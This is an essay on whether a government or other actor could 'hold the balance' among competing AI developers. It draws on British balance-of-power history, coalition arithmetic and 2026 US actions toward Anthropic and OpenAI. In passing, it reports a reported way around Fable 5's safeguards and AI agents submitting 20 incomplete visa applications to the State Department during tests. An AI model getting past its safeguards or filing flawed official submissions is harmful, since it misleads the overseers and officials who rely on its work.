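# Could any actor hold the balance among competing AI developers?

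## What does it mean to hold the balance, and how did Britain do it?

The balance of power is a condition in which no state is strong enough to dictate to its rivals. Campbell and Burns, in *Balance of Power*, quote an older definition from international law, a "just equilibrium" among nations. States usually maintain this balance by allying against the strongest of them. A holder of the balance, or balancer, stands outside the contest, supports the weaker side, and switches if that side becomes the stronger one, so that nobody wins outright. The standard example is Britain, which for long periods kept out of continental Europe's quarrels until one power threatened to dominate the continent, and then joined that power's enemies.

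The idea may also apply to artificial intelligence (AI). A small number of companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, compete to train the most capable AI models, and the two governments compete as well. Some people fear that one competitor will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals and stay ahead for good. If that could happen, an outsider able to keep the competitors evenly matched would be very valuable, and Britain is the natural example to study to learn what that role involves.

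### Balancing, bandwagoning and the balancer

A state that faces a much stronger neighbour can balance, by joining the weaker side against the stronger, or bandwagon, by joining the stronger side in the hope of safety or a share of the winnings. The philosopher David Hume's 1752 essay *Of the Balance of Power* gives Hiero, king of Syracuse, as an example of balancing. Hiero was an ally of Rome, but he sent help to Carthage, Rome's great rival, when its hired soldiers revolted. Hume quotes the Greek historian Polybius, who explained that Hiero wanted to keep both his lands in Sicily and Rome's friendship, and could count on neither if Carthage fell and left Rome unopposed.

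Hiero reasoned as a balancer does, but he lacked decisive weight, meaning enough power to change which side comes out ahead. Rome took Syracuse and eventually destroyed Carthage. An actor can also have decisive weight but no policy of using it to keep the contest level. A kingmaker, for example, can decide who wins, and may well end the contest by doing so.

People use "balance of power" for both a fact and a duty, which has caused much confusion. Campbell and Burns distinguish the claim that relations among states always tend towards equilibrium from the advice that statesmen must watch the equilibrium and repair it. The claim is weak as a general law. Nine scholars, including William Wohlforth, looked beyond modern Europe and collected eight cases in which the weaker states failed to balance and one power took over, among them Assyria, Rome and the Qin conquest of China. If equilibrium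 does not maintain itself, somebody's policy has to produce it, and that is the balancer's role.

Writers on international relations long argued about how much the balancer mattered without studying the role closely. In *The place of the balancer in balance of power theory* (1989), Michael Sheehan tried to piece the role together from three centuries of scattered remarks. The hardest part of the role is being indifferent to which power is strongest. In 1675, William of Orange, the Dutch leader who later became William III of England, was fighting France with Spain on his side. He said that if the Habsburgs, Spain's ruling family, became the aggressors, he would be "as much a Frenchman as I am now a Spaniard". The English politician Viscount Bolingbroke added that neither resentment nor affection had a place in such calculations.

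### From Guicciardini to Churchill

The English took the image of the balance from Italy. Francesco Guicciardini, a Florentine, opened his history of the Italian wars with a balance among the Italian states. Geoffrey Fenton's English translation came out in London in 1579, with a dedication to Elizabeth I that the biographical entry *Fenton, Sir Geoffrey* dates to 7 January of that year. Fenton told the queen that God had put into her hand "the balance of power and justice", to weigh the actions of the Christian kings as she pleased. He was complimenting a patron, and England was then much weaker than Spain. A century later, the pamphlet *The French intrigues discovered* (1681) used the image to make a claim about policy, describing France and Spain as the two scales of Europe and England as the beam that kept them even.

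*A Genealogy of the Balance of Power* (Andersen, 2016) finds that "balance of power" became a term of open political controversy only in the middle of the seventeenth century. The older fear was of "universal monarchy", one ruler over all Europe, and the English in turn accused Spain, the Dutch and France of seeking it. English politicians used this accusation to justify wars on the Dutch, and opponents of those wars then appealed to the balance of power to argue that France was the real danger. A balancer has to decide who is strongest before it can oppose them, and the Dutch episode is a warning that people who want a war for other reasons will try to influence that decision.

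The fullest official statement of the doctrine came much later. Eyre Crowe (1907), in *Perceptions of German Foreign Policy in England*, a memorandum he wrote inside the British Foreign Office, derived the policy from geography. Britain was an island with distant colonies, and it could survive only with the strongest navy. A strong navy makes a country the neighbour of every state with a coast, so all of them have reason to fear it. If they all combined, Britain would lose, since it had no great army and imported its food. It therefore had to make its power tolerable to most other states by defending the independence they all wanted. Crowe concluded that Britain must be the enemy of any state that threatened the independence of others, throwing its weight "now in this scale and now in that". He thought free trade also made British power more tolerable, because countries that could not rule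 the sea themselves would rather Britain did than anyone else.

Crowe thought this came close to a law of nature, and he put it so strongly because he went on to ask in the memorandum whether Germany was the next power Britain had to oppose. Winston Churchill stated the same rule more plainly in 1936, after his cousin Lord Londonderry accused him of being obsessed with Germany. Churchill replied that British policy for four hundred years had been to oppose the strongest power in Europe by combining other countries against it, and that he would oppose France just as hard if it tried to dominate Europe.

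### The war against Louis XIV

The war over the Spanish succession shows most clearly how this worked in practice. Charles II of Spain died childless in 1700 and left his whole empire to a grandson of Louis XIV of France. France was already formidable. In the eighth of his *Letters on the Study and Use of History*, Bolingbroke recalled that France had fought the principal powers of Europe without an ally, come out with the advantage, and then kept arming while others cut their forces.

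England did not join the war at once. In 1701 William III recognised the new Spanish king, and Austria began fighting France in Italy while England was still at peace. In September William made an alliance with the Austrian emperor and the Dutch. Louis meanwhile recognised the exiled Catholic claimant to the English throne, which angered Parliament far more than the fate of Spain had. British History Online's *Sixth parliament* gives the full text of William's speech when he opened a new Parliament at the end of December. He said that France now disposed of Spain as if it were its own property and had surrounded its neighbours, so that they bore the costs of war while nominally at peace. English trade, he warned, would soon be precarious. He said all Europe was at a standstill until the members decided, and closed with the hope of seeing England "hold the Balance of Europe".

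The measures Parliament then voted are a fair list of the balancer's tools. It promised 6 per cent interest to anyone who lent towards £600,000 for the fleet. It set the English share at 40,000 soldiers to act with the allies and 40,000 men at sea. Not all the soldiers were English, because William also paid for German troops. The socialist Hyndman was still complaining about this practice in 1881, in *England For All*. He thought it betrayed the country's real strength, which lay at sea. England declared war in May 1702, two months after William's death.

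The victories of Britain's army under the Duke of Marlborough, Churchill's ancestor, created a new problem, because the allies were now fighting to put an Austrian prince on the Spanish throne. Andersen describes how Bolingbroke objected that this would reunite the old empire of Charles V, the sixteenth-century ruler of both Spain and Austria, and tip the balance toward Austria. In 1711 the Austrian candidate inherited Austria and became emperor, which made the objection hard to answer. Bolingbroke, by then a minister, helped to negotiate the Treaty of Utrecht of 1713. Louis's grandson kept Spain and its American colonies but gave up his claim to the French crown, while Austria took the Spanish Netherlands and much of Spanish Italy. Britain left the war without joining France, and Austria, which fought on alone for another year, felt abandoned. A few years later Britain allied with France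 for about a decade and a half.

Britain itself gained Gibraltar, Minorca, Newfoundland, Nova Scotia, a contract to ship enslaved Africans to Spanish America, and French recognition of the Protestant succession. Doubts about British motives start with these gains.

### What made the role possible

Britain's first advantage was the sea. It let Parliament debate in January 1702 whether to enter a war that other countries had been fighting for months, and a defeat on the continent would not have brought a French army to London the following week. In *The Idea of a Patriot King*, Bolingbroke compared Britain to an amphibious animal that must come ashore now and then but is safest and strongest in the water. He argued that it should fight on land only as far as the occasion required, not as far as its allies wished. He also complained that Britain had in practice wasted itself on armies, so the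 detached, economical balancer described in textbooks was partly an ideal that British politicians accused one another of betraying.

Holding the balance also required money, most of it from sources the continental powers could not easily reach. Britain earned it from trade and colonies. Hume, in a passage reprinted in *The Balance of Power and Future Peace*, credited the country with "advantages of riches and situation". William, in his speech, also stressed public credit, urging the Commons never to let anyone lose by lending on Parliament's word. A government that can borrow cheaply can spend more on a war than its size would suggest, and can hire foreign soldiers to do part of the fighting.

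Britain also wanted little territory on the continent itself. At Utrecht it took Gibraltar, Minorca and some colonies, none of which its allies were fighting for. The exception was Hanover, a German state that the British kings also ruled from 1714. Their opponents at home regularly accused them of spending British money to protect it.

The sea also gave Britain time to watch a contest and come in late. It could not wait indefinitely, and William warned Parliament that if it missed this opportunity it should not hope for another. Campbell and Burns describe a more extreme case in the nineteenth-century United States. Americans were so far away that Europe would have had to fall very far under one power's control before they were in any danger, so for a century they mostly ignored the European balance. Britain seems to have been at a useful distance, near enough to care who won and far enough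 away to choose when to act. Whether anything in AI corresponds to Britain's position depends heavily on how fast the contest moves.

### Did Britain mean it?

The main objection is that Britain used the language of balance to cover the pursuit of its own supremacy overseas. The continental wars weakened its rivals while it collected colonies and bases, and no one held the balance at sea, where Britain intended to be predominant, as Crowe said. Britain also left some imbalances alone. Campbell and Burns observe that a reunited United States was not in Europe's interest during the American Civil War, but that Britain, the key power, declined to help the South because the risks nearer home were too great. The historian Paul Schroeder argues that the revolution of 1688, which brought William to the throne and England into its first long war with Louis XIV, was about religion and domestic politics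 and had little to do with balancing against France.

Andersen replies to Schroeder that the people involved did not keep these matters apart. They tied the danger from France to the Protestant religion, the public interest and the constitution, and from the 1670s opposition to France was the main debate in English politics. The best evidence for the following period comes from Sheehan's *The Sincerity of the British Commitment to the Maintenance of the Balance*, which compares the pamphlets and diplomatic correspondence of 1714 to 1763 with what Britain did. Contemporaries attacked the policy of maintaining the balance on many grounds, but none doubted that Britain held it. Sheehan concludes that the commitment was sincere but far from altruistic, because ministers believed that maintaining the balance served the national interest.

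That seems the right way to take the objection too. Private letters are better evidence of belief than speeches, and Britain's pursuit of colonies does not show that its ministers were pretending about Europe. It does show that the policy rested on self-interest. Britain could be trusted to oppose the strongest continental power because a state that dominated the continent would have threatened Britain too, but the policy did nothing to check British power overseas. Even if the ministers were sincere, the wars may not have been worth fighting. Edmund Burke blamed the balance of power for "innumerable and fruitless wars", and Woodrow Wilson, speaking in London in December 1918, condemned it as a system maintained by jealousy and the sword.

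The historian E. H. Carr argued that Britain could hold the balance only while the continent had three or four strong countries of roughly equal weight, and that after 1919 it no longer did. Britain went on acting as though it could restore the balance, and the policy ended in disaster.

### The two contests in AI

A balancer might be wanted in either of two contests in AI. The first is among companies. As of October 2026 the leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also training models at or near the frontier of capability. In China the main developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and the electronics maker Xiaomi. These companies compete for the same customers and researchers, and the lead has changed hands repeatedly.

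The other contest is between the United States and China. It involves chip factories, power stations, armies and export rules as well as the companies, and people worry that the winner would gain something closer to the old universal monarchy than to a share of a market. This contest has two sides, while the one among companies has ten or so. With many contestants, a modest actor may be able to make a weaker one competitive again. To tip a contest between two very large ones, it would need more weight than the whole gap between them.

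Balancing one contest can also unbalance the other. If the American government held back the strongest American company until the others caught up, the companies would be more evenly matched. But if a Chinese developer was close behind, the balance between the countries might shift toward China. European statesmen faced a similar problem at Utrecht, where the settlement that kept France and Spain apart also strengthened Austria.

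## What would a balancer among AI developers need?

Britain owed its position largely to geography and trade, and no actor in AI has the same combination of advantages. Asking what purpose each advantage served, and what else could serve it, gives six conditions. By definition, a balancer must be independent of the contest, have enough weight to decide it, and have no ambition to win it. It must also be safe from the contestants while it waits, able to see who is ahead, and believably ready to change sides.

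### The six conditions

A balancer must be free to help either side. If it depends on one contestant for income, protection or legal permission, it will have too much to lose by helping the rival when the rival needs it. *The place of the balancer in balance of power theory* mentions that Sweden under Charles XI hoped to hold the balance. Sweden had earlier depended partly on French subsidies, and in the early 1670s France used them to push it into attacking Brandenburg, in a war that went badly. Charles later took back crown lands from the nobility, which let Sweden pay for its own army and gave it some room to stand between France and France's enemies. An investor with a large stake in one AI developer is in the position of Sweden before that reform, because it loses money whenever it strengthens a rival.

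An independent actor can hold the balance only if its support is enough to decide the outcome. This support must be something the competitors need and the balancer can give or withhold, as Britain did with ships, soldiers and money. In AI, it might be computing power, capital, skilled staff, customers or permission to operate. Prestige matters only as far as it influences who gets these.

The balancer must also not want to win. If it does, it will help the weaker side only until it has overtaken both. The weaker side, knowing this, may prefer to settle with the leader. In *The Law of Nations* (1758), the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel wrote that Europe accepted Britain as a balancer because the English seemed to have lost their taste for conquest, so their wealth and fleets gave them great influence without making other states fear for their liberty. The American strategist Nicholas Spykman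 was more cynical. He argued in *America's Strategy in World Politics* (1942) that states like a balance that neutralises everyone else and leaves them with the deciding voice.

Spykman's point is a good reason to state the condition narrowly. Britain wanted colonies and trade, but not control of the continent, which the others were fighting over. A balancer in AI could likewise seek money, votes or influence, as long as it is not trying to build the dominant AI itself.

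A balancer needs to be safe from the contestants so that it can wait before choosing a side. A weak state next to a strong one often sides with it because it has no alternative. An AI developer cannot invade anyone, but it can cut off a customer's access to its models, hire away a rival's staff or buy a company outright, and a government can add sanctions, tariffs and cyberattacks. An actor exposed to these measures may have to choose a side early, and will probably choose the one that could hurt it most.

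A balancer would also need to know how strong each developer is. European governments could at least count regiments and warships, but an AI developer's strongest model may be unreleased, and the developer decides what outsiders learn about it. Developers have reasons to mislead a balancer, since the leader gains by looking weaker than it is when the balancer is choosing whom to help. The balancer also has to judge more than capability. The political scientist Stephen Walt argued that states respond to threats, which depend on a rival's resources, nearness, ability to attack and apparent intentions. By the same reasoning, a developer with a slightly worse model but far more computing power and a friendly government might be closer to dominating the rest than the developer with the best model.

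Finally, both sides have to believe that the balancer will change sides. This restrains the leader, which expects to face a coalition if it pulls further ahead, and the side receiving help, which expects to lose that help if it goes too far. William of Orange's promise to side with France if the Habsburgs became the aggressors was a threat to his own ally. As a result, nobody trusts the balancer very much. Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the mid-twentieth century, wrote in *Politics Among Nations* (1948) that the holder of the balance has no permanent friends or enemies. That is awkward for modern governments and companies, which plan through long contracts and standing alliances that they would have to be willing to break.

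Some of these conditions conflict. Most ways of gaining weight over AI developers, such as investing in them, selling to them or governing them, also make the balancer depend on them. To see who is ahead, an outsider probably needs access to the developers' internal work, which developers are more likely to give to a partner than to a stranger. Britain avoided this problem because the sea and the trade that crossed it gave it both weight and independence.

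### When can a third actor tip the contest?

Decisive weight is the only condition that simple arithmetic can define exactly. Suppose three actors A, B and C have strengths of 45, 40 and 15, and the side with the greater total wins. A beats B if C stays out, but loses if C joins B, because B and C total 55. C is decisive because its strength of 15 is greater than the gap of 5 between A and B.

Now suppose the strengths are 52, 33 and 15. C is as strong as before, but B and C together have only 48, so A wins even if C joins B. The gap between A and B is 19, more than C's 15. C's power to decide depends on its strength relative to that gap, so C can lose that power without becoming weaker if A grows at B's expense.

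A small actor can sometimes hold the balance. Jonathan Swift wrote of politics inside a state, in his *Discourse of the Contests and Dissensions* (1701), that the balance among three parties could be "held by the weakest", who keeps the scales even by moving weight between them.

C's strength also has an upper limit. If C is stronger than A, it becomes the power that A and B should worry about and can no longer act as an outsider who settles their quarrels. A balancer is most reassuring when it is weaker than both contestants. To also be decisive, C must have a strength between the gap (A minus B) and B. If A is 45 and B is 40, C can be between 5 and 40. If A is 52 and B is 33, C must be between 19 and 33. The range disappears when A is twice as strong as B, because the gap then equals B's strength. Past that point, C can decide the contest only if it is stronger than B.

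A balancer must also decide how much of its weight to use. In the contest of 45 against 40, C needs to add only 5 to B to make the sides equal. If it adds all 15, B's side leads by 55 to 45. That is harmless if C can take its contribution back, as Britain took its army home from Flanders. If B keeps the contribution, B has more than half of the total strength, and C has helped create a new leader that it can no longer counterbalance. C cannot take back technical knowledge, because a developer that has learned how to train a better model cannot be made to forget it.

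C may side with B even if it does not care about balance. The political scientist William Riker argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that people dividing a prize will form winning coalitions no larger than they need, because each extra member takes a share. If A, B and C have strengths of 45, 40 and 15, the smallest winning coalition is B and C, with 55. If the partners divide the winnings in proportion to strength, C gets 15 out of 55 with B, or about 27 per cent, and 15 out of 60 with A, or 25 per cent, so a purely selfish C slightly prefers the weaker side. But this requires a prize that the winners can share. If the prize is a decisive strategic advantage that only one developer can hold, C's share depends on that developer's goodwill after it has won, and C could put little trust in a promise from either side.

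### The Shapley-Shubik index

In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik (1954) proposed a way to measure how often an actor holds the swing position. They designed it for voting, where a member's share of the votes can be a very poor guide to its influence. They suppose that actors join a coalition one at a time, and they call the actor whose arrival first makes the coalition strong enough to win the pivot. An actor's index is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which it is the pivot, so the actors' indices add up to one.

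Three actors can join in six orders. A coalition wins here if it has more than 50 of the 100 units of strength.

| Order of joining | Pivot when strengths are 45, 40, 15 | Pivot when strengths are 52, 33, 15 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B | A |
| A, C, B | C | A |
| B, A, C | A | A |
| B, C, A | C | A |
| C, A, B | A | A |
| C, B, A | B | A |

When A, B and C have strengths of 45, 40 and 15, each is the pivot in two of the six possible orders, so each has an index of one third. C has a third of A's strength but the same power to turn a losing coalition into a winning one, because any two of the three can beat the other. When the strengths are 52, 33 and 15, A is always the pivot, so A has an index of 1 and B and C have 0.

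The index shows how abruptly influence can disappear. If A grows from 45 to 49 while B shrinks to 36, the index doesn't change, and C still has one third. If A then takes two more points from B, C loses all its influence, and a balancer watching only its own resources would have no warning.

An actor can be pivotal without being a balancer. A and B have the same index as C, but both are trying to win. The index measures only weight, so the other five conditions need separate evidence.

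### What the arithmetic leaves out

A balancer would be least certain of the developers' relative strengths. There is no common unit for adding a developer's chips to its researchers, customers and unpublished methods, and developers can rank differently on each. When the contest is close, a small error can lead the balancer to back the stronger side. If A has a strength of 45 and B has 40, but C wrongly believes that B is ahead, C will add its 15 to A and produce a lead of 60 to 40. That lead could end the contest C was trying to prolong.

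Allies' combined strength may also be less than the sum of their individual strengths, because they duplicate work, argue about strategy and wait for each other to contribute. A partnership between AI developers with 40 and 15 units of computing power does not automatically produce a model trained on 55 units, and the partners may have to share secrets they would prefer to keep.

The index treats every order of joining as equally likely, but real actors prefer some partners to others. If C would never join A, A has no reason to court C, and B can count on C's support without offering anything. The contest is then 55 against 45, and C's bargaining power passes to B. This is why a balancer must be willing to change sides.

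The larger side does not always win, so an alternative is to give each side a chance of winning equal to its share of the total effort, as in the standard economic model of a contest, which goes back to Gordon Tullock. With 45 against B's 40, A then wins 53 per cent of the time if C stays out and 45 per cent if C joins B. With 52 against 33, A wins 61 per cent of the time if C stays out and 52 per cent if C joins B, so C lowers A's chances by nine points but A remains the favourite. In this model C always has some influence but can never guarantee the outcome. This seems a better picture of ordinary competition for customers, where luck and small advantages count. The all-or-nothing model is closer to what people fear from a decisive strategic advantage.

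The figures are also fixed, whereas AI developers grow at different rates, so a weight that is decisive one year may not be the next.

### Objections to the idea of a balancer

Scholars of international relations disputed the role of balancer most actively in the 1950s and 1960s. Inis Claude's *Power and International Relations* (1962) was one of the main critical works. In *The balance of power revisited*, Claude recalled that belief in the balance was then a large part of realist orthodoxy, and that it would have been safer for a young American scholar to assume its merits than to examine them.

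The bluntest critic was A. F. K. Organski, who argued in *World Politics* (1958) that the balancer was a fiction. In his view, states have economic, political and ideological ties that they cannot drop whenever the balance of power shifts, and none of them makes equilibrium its main aim. Britain fought for its own interests, as other states did. He also saw it as the world's leading power for much of the nineteenth century and the chief beneficiary of the existing order, so it was hardly an outsider.

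Kenneth Waltz objected in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that the idea of a balancer was a generalisation from the single case of Britain. The role required a would-be aggressor whose advantage was small enough for the balancer to offset. It also required a balancer with purely negative aims, since one that wanted something for itself might have to join the stronger side to get it. He thought these conditions too special and unlikely to support a general theory. Claude distinguished an automatic balance, a manual one that statesmen maintain by skill, and a semi-automatic one that relies on a holder. The semi-automatic version raises a similar worry, because the whole system depends on one unusual state and nothing guarantees that there will be one.

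A balancer could also come to dominate the actors it is supposed to balance. In a 1966 essay, Martin Wight, an English scholar who collected the meanings of "balance of power", noted that "holding" the balance can mean having a special duty to keep power evenly distributed, or simply having a special advantage over others. That advantage can easily grow into predominance, another of the meanings he collected. An actor that both sides must please can extract concessions from both, and after enough concessions it may be the strongest of the three.

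Morgenthau's account already contains an answer to Organski, because his balancer was not a disinterested judge. It could make its support, including its support for a peace settlement, conditional on terms that restored the balance, and it could secure its own national aims in either case. He required that the relative strength of the two sides decide which one it joined. Sheehan's study of the years 1714 to 1763 found that British ministers were both sincere and self-interested, which is evidence that sincerity and self-interest can coexist for a long time.

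A balancer's success also depends on what it is meant to achieve. Some writers credited the balance with keeping the peace, but *The place of the balancer in balance of power theory* finds that most, including George Liska in *International Equilibrium* (1957), thought its function was to preserve the system of independent states. By that standard, a balancer that fights often and profits from it still succeeds if no state has absorbed the rest. The equivalent in AI would be the survival of several independent developers, which would not mean that they were careful or that their products were safe.

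## Could a government balance the AI companies on its own soil?

Britain stood outside the continent whose wars it tried to settle, whereas a home government has authority over its own AI companies, which operate under its laws, sell to its agencies and often need its permission. It is therefore better placed than anyone to decide the contest among them. But it also competes with other states, and those companies are among its main strengths in that competition, so it has a reason to leave the strongest of them alone. The US government's repeated interventions with its AI developers in 2026 give some idea of which of these roles comes first.

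### What a government can do to its own developers

A government has at least six levers over a developer, and it could pull most of them in either direction.

| Lever | To help a trailing company | To hold back a leading one |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Give it contracts, which bring income and reassure other customers | Cancel its contracts, or stop other contractors from using its products |
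| Competition law | Make the leader license technology to it or open services to it | Stop the leader from buying rivals, or break it up |
| Licences and access orders | Approve its releases quickly | Delay or suspend a release, or limit who may use it |
| Security classification | Give its staff clearance to see secret tests and research | Classify a model or method so that the company cannot sell it freely |
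| Public compute | Give it computing time that it could not afford | Little direct effect |
| Mandatory audits | Give it independent proof that its product is safe | Make the company fix faults before release |

These measures work at very different speeds. An access order can take effect the evening it is issued, while an antitrust case can take years. The Justice Department sued Google over its dominance of internet search in October 2020. A judge ruled against the company in August 2024 and decided the remedies in September 2025.

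Some of these levers can also help the strongest company. Classification hurts a company that wants to sell its model, but it protects a leader's methods from rivals who would copy them. Audits take a larger share of a small developer's income than of a big one's. OpenAI has published its own blueprint for federal rules, which includes risk evaluations, outside audits and a requirement that companies comply before they can sell to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the duties in the blueprint form a sequence, and that the most important ones depend on earlier steps OpenAI left out. A government that adopted such a plan would also be taking its rules from one of the competitors.

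Public compute is the most direct way to strengthen a trailing company, but the American government spends too little to do it. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The years differ and the first figure excludes defence, but the gap is more than thirty to one, too wide for those differences to matter much.

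The government's strongest tools therefore weaken a leading company, which can put a close foreign rival ahead. For example, the leading American company might have a strength of 52, the second 40 and the best Chinese company 45. If the government suspends the American leader's newest model and so reduces its strength to 40, the two American companies are level, but the Chinese company is ahead of both.

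It would be better to raise the second company to 52. The government could do this without weakening the first, because two companies can use the same method at once. In 1956, an antitrust settlement required AT&T, the telephone monopoly, to license its existing patents to other firms without royalties. A similar order for AI would have to cover unpublished methods as well as patents, and no later order could undo the transfer. Such an order would also make leading less profitable, which might slow all the American companies.

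### The dispute over military use

The American government's dispute with Anthropic began over a contract. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), Anthropic's terms prohibited using its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted that it must be free to use anything it buys for any lawful purpose.

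In February, after the talks failed, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically used only for foreign adversaries. Military contractors, suppliers and partners had to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic, which endangered a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and much of its business with companies that do defence work.

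Days earlier, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, Hegseth had proposed making Anthropic supply its technology under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Judge Rita Lin in California found this hard to reconcile with the designation, since the proposal treated the company as essential to national security and the designation treated it as a threat. On 27 August she ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The department could choose another vendor, she wrote, but could not use national security as an excuse to punish a critic.

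A federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on 25 September in a parallel case about a second designation under another rule. It voted two to one to let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in their work for the department. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would refuse a task the contract allowed. They did not dispute the California judge's conclusions, but held that a company could be a supply chain risk without any bad motive.

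The Pentagon wanted control over how it used a model and, according to Lin's findings, the administration also wanted to make an example of Anthropic. The dispute had little to do with how far ahead the company was. Any rival that accepted the Pentagon's terms stood to gain the work Anthropic lost, whether that rival was ahead or behind. Together, the two rulings suggest that American courts will leave a government trying to balance AI companies considerable room to exclude one from defence work, but less room to punish it across the whole economy.

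### The June access orders

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on AI and security that seemed to promise restraint. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) stresses that the order expressly disclaimed any authority to require licences or permits for AI models. Developers could voluntarily give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release, and the National Security Agency would run classified tests of what such models could do. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's note to clients, describes the order as a scaled-back version of a draft Trump was due to sign on 21 May. He rejected that draft hours before the signing, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser and a venture capitalist, raised concerns.

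Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to do roughly what it had disclaimed. It told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using its two newest models. Mythos 5, the more powerful one, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 was a version with extra safeguards for the public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. To ensure it complied, the company shut off both models for every customer, including Americans.

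The government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which it said a trusted partner had found. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identified that partner as Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also develops AI models. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor flaws, and that other models on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It said that applying the same standard to every developer would practically stop new releases across the industry.

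On 26 June the government let about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos again. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, its new flagship series, only to a small group of partners. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the government had asked for this limit, and the company complied but objected to making such a process the long-term default. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials were approving access customer by customer. Outsiders disagree about how free OpenAI was to refuse. Winter-Levy's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) treats the request as an effective ban.

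The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and the limits on OpenAI ended later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that in exchange Anthropic had promised to look for security risks in its models, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards and releases, for future models as well as Fable and Mythos (Hindustan Times, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

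Of all the measures the government took in 2026, this order had the effect most like balancing. The government kept a leading company's best models off the market for nearly three weeks and then released them, and it could have done the same to whichever company led next. By the end of June it had put two leading companies under similar limits. But officials said they were worried about hacking, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout. Lutnick presented the final approval of Fable as a way to strengthen America's leadership in AI, which is a competitor's goal. That goal also made the order a problem for the government as well as for Anthropic, because allied governments, which had only just received Mythos, lost it too.

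The episode also showed companies that a report about a competitor's product can get it taken off the market within days, before the competitor has seen the evidence. Amazon probably had little wish to hurt a company it had invested in, but a rival with no such stake would have more to gain from making a similar report.

### The investigation, the accord and the Force

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces both competition and consumer protection law, so it could in principle police the contest among developers. The investigation it confirmed on 30 September concerns possible harm to consumers from OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) contrasts it with a 2024 inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The 2024 inquiry examined how the deals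 might affect competition, which is closer to a balancer's concern because a big company that finances a challenger may also be able to restrain it.

The new investigation may still matter, since the FTC planned to compel executives to hand over documents and testify. But the agency does not seem to intend to slow anyone down. According to ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA*, an unnamed senior official said that the United States absolutely had to win the race to superintelligence and that the agency was not telling the companies to stop.

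A day earlier Trump had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of six companies. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that it created no new legal duties. The companies agreed to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and give a committee of independent directors responsibility for the whole system.

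According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord provides for no common government auditor or single testing method, so each company picks its own auditor. Such audits would be a poor guide to which company is ahead. The signatories are all large and made the same promises, so the accord gives none of them an advantage over the others. It may help them against smaller developers, since the signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards that others could later have to follow.

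On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the head of the FTC and the Pentagon's research chief as vice-chairs, Hegseth as a member and Sacks as an outside participant. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that it had no durable strategy backed by Congress.

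Clayton has since said that the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat". In an interview covered by MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), his main proposal was to make developers report incidents. One of his examples was that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. He also said that the government should stay informed without holding developers back. On 5 November the Justice Department added a task force of its own, which Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes as aimed at foreign states, organised crime and fraud. A government acting as a police officer would enforce the same rules on every company, whichever one was ahead.

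### How China controls its developers

The Chinese government faces fewer legal obstacles. Segal argues that the interests of China's technology companies and the state sometimes diverge, but that the Communist Party is clearly in command, setting long-term strategy and steering private effort towards it. Its policy of military-civil fusion also speeds the transfer of technologies such as AI to the armed forces. Segal thinks this gives China an advantage over the United States, where the relationship between the government and technology companies is less settled.

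Beijing has shown that it will curb a leading company. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market flotation of Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, two days before trading was due to start. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for pressing merchants not to sell through its rivals. The fine was a genuine use of competition law, and Alibaba's competitors benefited. But the campaign followed a speech in which Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised financial regulators, and it left all the large platforms more careful to please the Party.

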